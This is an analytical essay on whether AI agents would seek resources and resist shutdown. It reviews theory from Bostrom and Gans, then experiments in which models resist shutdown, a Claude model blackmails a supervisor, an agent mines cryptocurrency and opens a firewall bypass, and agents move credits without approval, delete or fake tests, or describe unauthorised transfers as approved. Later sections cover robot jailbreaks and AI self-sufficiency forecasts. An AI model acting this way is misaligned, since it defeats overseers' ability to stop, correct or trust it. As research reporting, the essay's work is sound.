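Bostrom replies with the example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it keeps checking. The battery agent would be in the same position. If it is 99% sure that production has doubled and each recount removes 90% of the remaining doubt, the first recount adds 0.9 percentage points of confidence, the second 0.09 and the third 0.009. Because the gains never quite reach zero, an agent with nothing better to do would keep recounting, and might keep acquiring computers for the task.

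But this reasoning works only if recounting uses up nothing the agent cares about. If its goal included a penalty equivalent to 0.1 percentage points for each recount, the agent would stop after the first. Developers could add such a penalty, but it would have to cover the right things. An agent that cared about saving electricity but not farmland could still build its new computers on somebody's farm.

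The wording of a satiable goal matters too. An agent that wants production to double once can stop when it has doubled, but one that wants it to stay doubled forever is like Tarsney's agent that is easy to please. It already has what it wants, so further power is useful mainly for defence, and many things might one day threaten a battery plant.

Short horizons also weaken the incentive to acquire resources, but only partly. An agent that discounts the future by 10% a year values a battery delivered in ten years at about 35% of one delivered today. A mine that takes ten years to produce anything would have to return nearly three times its cost. But Bostrom points out that the agent discounts future costs as well as benefits, so a mine worth starting today would be equally worth starting in a century. Discounting therefore rules out slow projects but doesn't set a date when the agent stops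 expanding.

A strict deadline does limit which resources are worth acquiring. An agent that cares only about this week's output has no use for a mine that opens in ten years. But a deadline can also make an agent reckless with whatever is within reach. In Russell's example, a machine gives everybody tumours because it has to find a cure for cancer quickly.

Risk matters most to an agent that already has a lot to lose. Suppose an agent can keep what it has or try to seize more. Success gets it everything it wants, which counts as 1, and if it fails, people shut it down and it gets 0. An agent whose present position is worth 0.9 should try only if failure is less than 10% likely, while one at 0.1 should try even if the chance of failure is just under 90%. Satiable goals therefore also help because an agent that has them needs fewer resources to stay near 0.9. Caution doesn't always favour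 people, though, because an agent that dislikes uncertainty may want larger reserves and may regard the people who can switch it off as a source of uncertainty.

### The cost of controlling what one acquires

Gaining power also takes resources, and the economist Joshua Gans (2018) modelled this in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In his "jungle" economy, the stronger can take whatever the weaker have instead of trading for it. An AI that wants paperclips ends up with everything if it is stronger than every human and would still benefit from more resources when it already had nearly all of them. An AI whose goal can be satisfied with less doesn't meet the second condition, so it leaves something for people.

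Becoming stronger uses resources, so the AI also has to decide how strong to become. Suppose that ten people each own 10 units of metal, and that becoming strong enough to rob the k weakest uses k² units in total. Robbing the fifth person gains the AI 10 units and uses 9 more, so it is worthwhile. Robbing the sixth would also gain 10 but use 11 more, so the AI stops at five. It would take everything only if each extra person's resources were worth more than those needed for the extra strength.

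Gans then asks how the AI would become stronger. He assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks. An AI specialising in research would be safe, because it couldn't take anything by force. An AI specialising in accumulating power would want resources for itself and would be stronger than the paperclip AI, which would then lose its metal and make no paperclips. The paperclip AI would have the same problem controlling the power-seeking AI that people have controlling the paperclip AI. Being superintelligent, it would foresee this and leave the power-seeking AI switched off. It would then be too weak to seize resources and would have to trade for them.

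This ingenious argument makes the neglected point that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also understand the danger of creating a more powerful one. But it depends on the new AI having different goals. Gans accepts that the result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goals, because it can then become powerful without handing control to anyone else. Making copies of itself might work equally well, since a copy that also wants paperclips has little reason to take the original's resources to make them. The AI therefore restrains itself only until it solves its own alignment problem, which a superintelligence might find easier than people do.

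An agent with a modest goal might have even less reason for restraint than Gans's paperclip AI, which holds back from building a more powerful machine because that machine would take metal that the paperclip AI wants. Suppose the modest agent wants battery production to at least double and doesn't care what happens after that. It could make success very likely by building a second agent that wants as many batteries as possible. It would lose control of the second agent but wouldn't mind, because the second agent would pass the target on the way.

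Satiable goals are therefore not safe just because they are small. The goal could require production to roughly double and treat overshooting as failure, or it could take into account the side effects of anything the agent builds. Both changes would help, but with the first the agent would again recount endlessly, and with the second somebody would have to decide which side effects matter. The argument also doesn't show that a modest agent would usually build an immodest one. If restarting idle production lines is easier, a modest agent has no reason to do anything more ambitious.

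### What a body adds

None of these arguments depends on whether the agent has a body. Lithium is as useful to a software agent that wants batteries as it is to one with mining trucks. A body does change which resources an agent can take directly. A software agent might take over idle computers or steal from a badly protected bank account, but it has to pay, persuade or trick people to get lithium dug up, whereas an agent with mining trucks can dig it up itself.

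A body makes more outcomes reachable, so agents with many different goals would find one useful. A software agent could have a reason to acquire one, unless hiring people were cheaper. Bodies are also expensive to maintain, and a fleet of driverless diggers is harder to hide than a computer program.

In Gans's model, a body could make strength easier to acquire. If it cut the cost of robbing the k weakest people from k² to half of k², the tenth victim would add 10 units of metal and 9.5 units of cost. The AI would then rob all ten people instead of five, even though its goal and the value of the metal had not changed.

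## What current AI systems show about goals and resources

Researchers have begun to test whether existing AI systems hold on to goals, resist shutdown or take resources, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts capable agents will. The results are hard to interpret because the same behaviour can have several causes. For example, an agent running a battery plant might ignore an order to stop because it has a goal of its own. In that case, the goal should also show up in unrelated jobs and persist after a clear order to drop it. The agent might instead be over-persistent, pursuing an assigned task further than the person who assigned it would want. Or the test itself might have caused the behaviour, for instance because the order looked like a trick.

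### Preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that language models already have value systems. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, and looked for scores that would explain the answers:

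probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value a model seems to place on an event, σ is how much that value varies from one question to the next, and Φ is the bell-curve function that turns the result into a probability. If the gap between two averages equals the combined variation, the model should choose the event with the higher average about 84% of the time. No set of scores would fit a model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The largest models did this in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three events, and the scores fitted larger models' choices better than those of smaller models.

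Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Models of all sizes moderately favoured events that gave an AI power without coercion, but larger models mostly disfavoured power that depends on physical force. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This fits Bostrom's prediction that agents protect their goals, but Mazeika and colleagues accept that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

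Critics have questioned how coherent the preferences are. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reasoned that a model that would rather save ten whales than build a library should also rather save twenty. They took 100 statements, wrote a sequence of seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%. Coherence did not rise with size, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini.

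This test is strict because one small dip among seven versions fails the whole sequence. Most models still chose better versions more often overall. They seem to have real leanings that don't fit on a single scale. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) likewise argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one.

A more serious objection is that the preferences may not motivate anything. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had stable preferences. The fitted scores predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or low.

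Judges who didn't know which prize was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons. The 95% interval, 48.7% to 53.6%, includes the 50% expected by chance. The models could do better work, since what they wrote after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. But when the prize went to a harmful cause, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no prize attached. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this may be a small example of a goal that came from training and that the developers wanted.

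The ranking results are mostly an artefact of forcing the model to choose. A model that must answer "A" or "B" will show a leaning towards one, but it hasn't done anything to bring that outcome about.

### Shutdown

Shutdown tests at least measure what models do. The best-known come from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews its tests of 13 models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

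Changing the instructions had a large effect. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was also told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work. The rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over literally everything else.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran 1,000 times under each set of instructions. The measure was stricter than Palisade's, because anything other than immediate compliance counted as a failure:

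| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after the shutdown | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three sets of instructions, in 500 runs each. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.3%. A drive to survive should have been strongest when the model expected a replacement, and should not have disappeared once the maths was done. The simplest explanation for the failures to comply is that the models were too persistent at an assigned task. The test probably contributed too, since in a third of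 the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

A commenter on the post objected that the theory predicts this over-persistence. The commenter argued that an agent resists shutdown because it can't finish its work if it is off, though for now it cares more about explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that such reasoning is specific to the task and is poor evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. These positions are closer than they sound. An ordinary assigned goal can evidently be enough to produce resistance, so the absence of a survival drive is not reassuring. But a battery agent that resists only until someone gives it a clear order is far less dangerous than one that keeps resisting.

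Thorstad also discusses a test in which Claude 4 could work out from invented company emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail is harder to excuse as a misunderstanding than an attempt to finish some maths problems. However, the threat doesn't establish that the model had a lasting goal. It may have been acting out a dramatic story, since models in this line of experiments behaved differently depending on whether they believed the situation was real.

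Self-preservation can't fully explain such behaviour, because models may also protect other models. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. The scenario put unusual emphasis on the other model's fate, so it is hard to say whether the chatbots would do the same in ordinary work.

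Palisade Research also ran its shutdown test on a robot, as reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* A language model had to patrol a room by controlling a robot dog and looking through its camera, and a person sometimes pressed a large red shutdown button in the room. The model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to show that the real dog and the simulation differ, because a 30% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it in simulation.

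This again looks like over-persistence, this time in continuing the patrol. The body seems to have mattered little, since the model protected itself in ways such as editing the code that handled the button, which it could have done without a body.

An agent can also keep running because it treats the order to stop as fake. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put models in charge of a simulated computer system and sometimes sent them a genuine security alert telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%, although each alert carried the correct code. Claude's stated reason was that an impostor had stolen the code, because the message arrived through the user channel instead of the operator channel. The experimenters had no way to use the operator channel mid-conversation, so the result was largely an artefact of their set-up.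 It still shows a practical difficulty, since training an agent to guard against fraud can also lead it to distrust genuine orders from its owners.

The same experiment produced a clearer case of an agent trying to stay in operation. In some runs, the instructions warned that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. When its score was too low, Claude often went back to repair earlier failures and wrote that it was doing so to get above 70%. This is self-preservation as a means, but Claude was responding to a threat in the instructions, and it tried to avoid termination by doing the assigned work better.

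### Money, computing power and access

The most striking report of an AI system acquiring resources comes from the training of ROME, an agent built by a team using Alibaba's cloud. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall alerted the team to the problem by flagging suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a break-in or a faulty setting, but the alerts kept returning, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

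The agent had diverted some of the team's graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. Nobody had asked for either action, and neither was needed for its assigned tasks. The team called them "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards an agent for successful results.

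ROME is difficult to classify. Mining coins didn't help with the software tasks, so it wasn't obviously over-persistence, and the firewall recorded real traffic on real servers. ROME could have had a goal of making money, or it could have picked up a habit from examples of code that training then failed to remove. The word "instrumental" implies that the coins were a means to something, but the team doesn't identify any purpose they served or say where they went. To establish that ROME had a goal, we would want to see it seek money in other ways after the team blocked this one.

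Two tests from 2026 measured resource acquisition more systematically. In *SysAdmin*, seven models carried out 2,800 ordinary administrative tasks, and an automated judge checked whether they took more control or resources than each task needed. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed on 40, or 1.4% of the total. After human review, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate for resource acquisition alone was 0.87% before human review.

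The judge flagged all 40 runs in a separate trial where a model had instructions to seek power, so it could detect at least some behaviour of this kind. Much of Gemini's score came from starting jobs further down the queue before anyone assigned them, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to confusion rather than strategy. More worryingly, the rate was 8.7% on tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% on those that took five or fewer. Long projects may therefore produce more of this behaviour than short tests suggest, although confusion could also build up over a long task.

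In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to find out why agents take resources. In one of their seven tasks, an agent has to keep a cloud service running when its budget is too small. It can cut back the service and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, it can take a shortcut by using an account with higher privileges or disabling controls that are about to shut a machine down. Ten models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

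Each task came in several versions, with 210 runs of each. The reported differences between versions work out as follows:

| Version of the task | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules on the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
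| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The agents took a permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. This is some of the best evidence that current models acquire things because they are useful, as in the theory of instrumental convergence. But the shortcut was useful for the assigned task. In 74 of the 83 cases that a closer review of the records confirmed, the agent had tried the official route first.

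In one run of the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 cut back the service, was still 500 credits short, and took exactly 500 from another team. An agent seeking unlimited credits would have had a reason to take more. GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked route, but reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. These shortcuts are therefore best described as over-persistence. They can still involve dishonesty, or something close to it, as when a Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

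Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none in 168 runs each. Claude's result is less reassuring because that model is good at telling tests from real use. Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* notes that one outside evaluator doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment for this reason. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs with clear signs that a model suspected a test, but a model can suspect one without writing it down.

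### Cheating on assigned tasks

Azarm and colleagues also caught agents cheating on their tasks, most often GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini. After struggling for 15 steps to set up a server, GPT-5.2 deleted the script that tested its work. GPT-5 Mini couldn't build a piece of database software, so it made a fake version that gave the answers needed to pass the tests.

Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest runs and never opened the test files, apparently because it moved on from difficult tasks after four or five steps. It completed at most 43% of its tasks under any set of instructions, while GPT-5.2 reached 75%. A clean record may therefore reflect a lack of persistence rather than better goals.

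Cheating usually makes an assigned task look finished, so it could be explained as over-persistence or carelessness about rules. Another possibility is that training has taught the agent to seek high scores in every job, even when its users would prefer an honest failure. High scores would then be a goal of the agent's own. The rate of cheating can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to test whether the agent still cheats after users clearly tell it that they prefer failure, and whether it seeks high scores where nobody has set it a task.

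### Robots that obey too readily

Studies of language models in robots mostly examine the opposite problem, in which a machine obeys a command it should refuse. Kikar's *חוקרים מזהירים*, a Hebrew news report, describes work by King's College London, the University of Birmingham and Carnegie Mellon University in which every model failed at least one safety test. The models approved actions such as taking crutches or a wheelchair away from disabled people, using sharp tools to intimidate, and photographing someone without consent. They usually refused openly dangerous commands, but people could get around this by putting the command in a story, a poem or a role-play.

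GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* describes a similar failure, in which a model carried out a dangerous instruction when it was presented as film dialogue. In all of these results, the harmful aim came from the person giving the order, and the model either followed the order too readily or failed to recognize what the action would do. None of the results suggests that the models had a goal of hurting anyone.

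Understanding the action takes physical common sense, because the same words can be safe or dangerous depending on the situation. Moving an empty wheelchair into the corridor is helpful unless its owner is in the bath. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care-home resident asking a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty", and the robot would need to know that this doesn't mean scalding.

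Rachman and colleagues, who write for Google DeepMind's policy publication, say the main requirement for robots is reliability, meaning that people can predict what a robot will do. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Reducing that to one mistake a day would take 99.99% reliability. Mistakes could be expensive in a factory and could kill someone in a hospital, even if the robot has no goals.

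Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* divides the safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers. Roughly, these concern whether a command makes sense in its setting, whether the movement is safe, and how people run the machine. The company compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because one layer can stop a hazard that slips through a hole in another. If three layers each independently missed one hazard in ten, one in a thousand would get through all three. But if a single language model made the judgement in every layer, they could all miss the same hazards, and the extra layers would add little.

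That is a good reason for the proposal in Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* that some safety layers should not depend on the AI being right. For example, a sensor can keep a robot's arm away from people's faces whatever the model has concluded. Such limits become more important as models control more of the robot. *Open questions in physical AI safety* explains that a model may only interpret camera images, plan a sequence of skills, or turn what it sees directly into movement. Another program can check a written plan, but a model that controls the motors directly may never produce one.

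A robot can be hard to stop even when it isn't trying to stay on. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration in Beijing in 2026, fell on its back and thrashed about until staff pinned it down. This was a malfunction and shouldn't be counted as resistance to shutdown.

### What a test of lasting aims would need

*The Case for Physical AI Safety* argues that robots let AI systems act on the physical world without first persuading a human. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson add that having a body may make a system much harder to shut off, but say the effects of embodiment on safety are still largely unknown.

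None of these experiments tests whether a system would hold an aim for months and pursue it through machines it controls. Each run in *SysAdmin* consisted of ten tasks with at most 25 turns each. The agents in *Instrumental Choices* had no long-running memory, and Palisade's dog patrolled one room. None of these systems could acquire something that would become useful only months later, as mines, factories and political influence usually do.

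A better test would let an agent run a battery plant for half a year. The testers would change its instructions several times, cancel some of its projects, and check whether it kept pursuing the same outcome regardless of its current job. They would also have to keep it from realising it was being tested. Azarm and colleagues recommend tests that last days or weeks, which would be a start. Longer tests with real machinery would give an agent considerable physical power before anyone knew whether it had aims of its own, so testers would probably have to begin with a simulated plant.

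## How far an AI without a body depends on people

An AI without a body can't push, stab or poison anyone itself, but it can cause physical harm by getting a person or a machine to act for it. The common objection that a program without a body can't hurt anyone therefore holds only for a system whose output nobody uses.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argue that an AI doesn't need a body to affect people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a system on the internet can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It can also get people to help by paying, tricking, blackmailing or just asking them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Existing models have already influenced what people do unintentionally.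 One caused hundreds to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, and when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, crowds of users demanded it back.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise treat a body as one channel of influence among several, alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They note that experiments have shown language models choosing and using software tools, but not running critical infrastructure reliably. How much an AI needs people also depends on its permissions. The battery agent needs an engineer to agree to a hotter drying oven if it can only recommend the change, but not if its account can change the setting.

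The objection therefore fails, but the reply leaves out that an AI system could have enormous influence over people and still need them to keep its electricity on. In the prison comparison, a crime boss may control half a city from his cell, but he still depends on the guards for food.

### What self-sufficiency would take

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, has tried to define the point at which AI would no longer need people. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026, she described a "self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, together with its physical base, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

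Most urgently, robots would have to maintain the power stations, the grid, the data centres and one another. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and were not replaced, half would be gone in under seven years.

Growth would be harder. At first the systems could make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but after that they would need more hardware. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and build new buildings and power stations. As good sites and materials ran short, they would need to find others or invent substitutes. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and with rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

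To survive without people, an AI would need machines already in place as well as the ability to use them. If people were still running the power stations by hand when they all died, even a brilliant AI might not be able to build robots before the electricity failed. Cotra doubts that installing the machines would lag behind the AI's ability by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would race to automate their own work.

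### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Dependence on people comes in degrees, unlike self-sufficiency, which an AI either has or lacks. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures dependence by how much output a sector would lose if all its people stopped working. Farming, like every other major sector so far, would lose 100%, because tractors and harvesters don't run farms by themselves.

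She says AI reaches adequacy when removing the people would no longer cut output to zero, because machines alone could produce something, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess programs have already reached supremacy, since a human partner only slows them down.

A battery plant that makes 1,000 cells an hour might make only 50 without its workers and 400 without its AI. Such a plant has passed adequacy but not parity. The losses are 95% and 60%, which add up to more than 100% because the workers and the AI make each other more productive. If better robots raised output without workers to 600 cells an hour, the plant would have passed parity, and at 1,050 it would have reached supremacy.

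Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequacy** | AI agents alone would make some progress | Machines alone would turn out some chips and power |
| **Parity** | Losing the agents would slow research more than losing the researchers | Losing the AI would cut production more than losing the workers |
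| **Supremacy** | Research would go faster without human researchers | Production would go faster without human workers |

She thinks research adequacy is very close and may already have been reached unnoticed, since no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely manage it. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year, because parity would in effect raise the number of researchers from thousands to millions. In *TasteVal*, a model chose experiments better than human experts did, which fits this view, although people had supplied the problems.

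She expects AI to automate production after it automates research. She thinks the AI that emerges from automated research will learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining work would be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate, which could still take a long time.

A superintelligence without a body could therefore reach supremacy in research while remaining below adequacy in production. It would design its own successors better than any human could, but people would still have to make the chips. Even adequacy in production would not make it fully self-sufficient. If machines could replace 5% of the chips each year without human help while 10% failed, the number of working chips would still fall, though more slowly than with no replacements.

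### Cotra and Lee on how soon

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

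Lee's caution comes from years of writing about robots. Six years before the debate, he saw simple wheeled robots delivering lunches at a university. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects repairs, some remaining human labour and thin profits. Even after someone builds a robot as capable as a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

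Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, as they are trying to do, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. Cotra and Lee also disagree about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Lee has doubts about the bodies too, especially the hands.

The best robot hands now match or surpass human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity, Hindustan Times reports. A person, for example, can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Elon Musk called the hand the main hardware problem with Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Optimus's fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant wear, and unlike human fingers, they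 can't heal.

If a robot can do a job when a person controls it remotely but not on its own, the problem is its AI rather than its body. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) describes such a case. Researchers at the company Physical Intelligence remotely controlled a robot through household tasks, including 176 successful attempts at turning a sock inside out, and trained a model on the recordings. The model then managed 10 of 15 tasks that a roboticist had devised as a challenge to the field, but it succeeded only 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task.

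That favours Cotra's diagnosis, since the same hands could do the work when people controlled them. But the software still needs to improve a lot. A robot with a 52% chance of completing each step of a five-step job would finish the job about 4% of the time. New situations are also difficult. A robot that picks boxes in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse needed training for every new item, and an AI population living alone would constantly meet unfamiliar jobs.

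For now, people control many humanoid robots remotely, whereas workers who follow an AI's instructions through earpieces are people directed by a machine. Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense says in The Straits Times' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* that most of the humanoids on show are either controlled remotely by people or limited to very specific paths and chores.

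### How many robots, and how long they last

The number of humanoid robots is small but growing quickly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000 full-size ones sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, roughly 77 times as many. Its humanoid figure excludes small and consumer models, which may be why ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) gives a figure of 14,400 for China alone.

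Worldwide shipments of humanoid robots passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Yu (2026) in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. Chinese makers supplied more than 97% of them, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). By September, Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. That was roughly ten times the rate of a few months earlier, according to The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*. Tesla has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, but Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach full speed.

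Forecasts for humanoid robots differ widely, even for the current year. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 robots to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*), while the data firm GGII expected Chinese output of 100,000 to 200,000. Bank of America estimates 90,000 worldwide in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*).

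Bank of America's figures imply that humanoid production nearly doubles every year. If it kept doubling after 2030, factories would have built about 38 million humanoids by the end of 2034. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, so robots could in theory match that number within her ten years.

The calculation assumes that no robot ever wears out. Factories would build about 19 million robots in 2034. If each lasted a year, about 19 million would be working at the end of 2034, but if each lasted a month, only 1.6 million would be. This is Lee's point about repair, and it is plausible, because Musk has said that one of the problems Tesla still has to solve is making sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

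Other makers are working on the same problem. The New York company Reflex wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. An elbow that bent every two seconds, day and night, would reach that number in about 15 months. The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors* reports that Atlas runs for about four hours and changes its own battery in under three minutes. Replacing a limb takes less than five minutes, but Boston Dynamics' chief executive still expects people to manage and maintain the machines. Fakti's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours* reports Agility Robotics' claim that the robot will work for 90 minutes after a nine-minute charge.

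Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. Unitree, a large Chinese maker, spent an average of 62,200 yuan (about $9,200) to produce each humanoid in 2025. But more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, data collection or research, so rising sales don't yet show that the robots can do useful work. Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The increase has begun, but he probably didn't mean robots used for entertainment.

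### Unwritten knowledge and the last workers

Robots would also need to know what to do. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know things that nobody wrote down, such as the setting that stops a particular machine from going wrong.

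Cotra responds that companies will train AI on this knowledge before any such disaster, because automating scarce experts is profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first argument seems stronger for chip factories, where demand far exceeds supply, than for the makers of obscure valves and solvents further up the supply chain, who have less reason to pay for such training. Her second depends on whether the system can complete enough slow physical trials before its existing chips wear out.

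Lee doesn't expect robots to replace people one for one. Most factory jobs suit a cheap, specialised machine bolted to the floor, with a person to bring parts and fix breakdowns. This automation could take over 95% or 99% of the work and stop there, because the rest needs a far more versatile robot. He therefore sees humanoids as an early warning. If robotics advances quickly but few humanoids appear, people probably still have an essential role.

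Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people the last 1% would require. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain an AI civilisation with only thousands of humans, who could be unskilled if the AI told them what to do. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered. For example, helping a robot in a Chilean mine would require someone in Chile.

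A rough calculation supports him. Suppose the supply chain has 100,000 mines, factories, power stations and repair depots, and each needs one person present at all times. Covering the 168 hours in a week takes an average of 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the sites would need about 420,000 people even if each were almost completely automated. Cotra's figure would require robots that can work unattended at nearly every site.

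### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought, a research organisation, uses "industrial explosion" to mean robots and factories building more robots and factories at an increasing rate. It expects this to start after AI itself begins to improve rapidly, and to happen in three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches through cameras, advises each person and plans for whole firms. Forethought estimates that workers would produce about twice as much, better-run firms would triple output, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin early, but it requires many people to accept a machine's instructions all day. Lee thinks such a society will be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people,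 and hopes nobody would put up with it.

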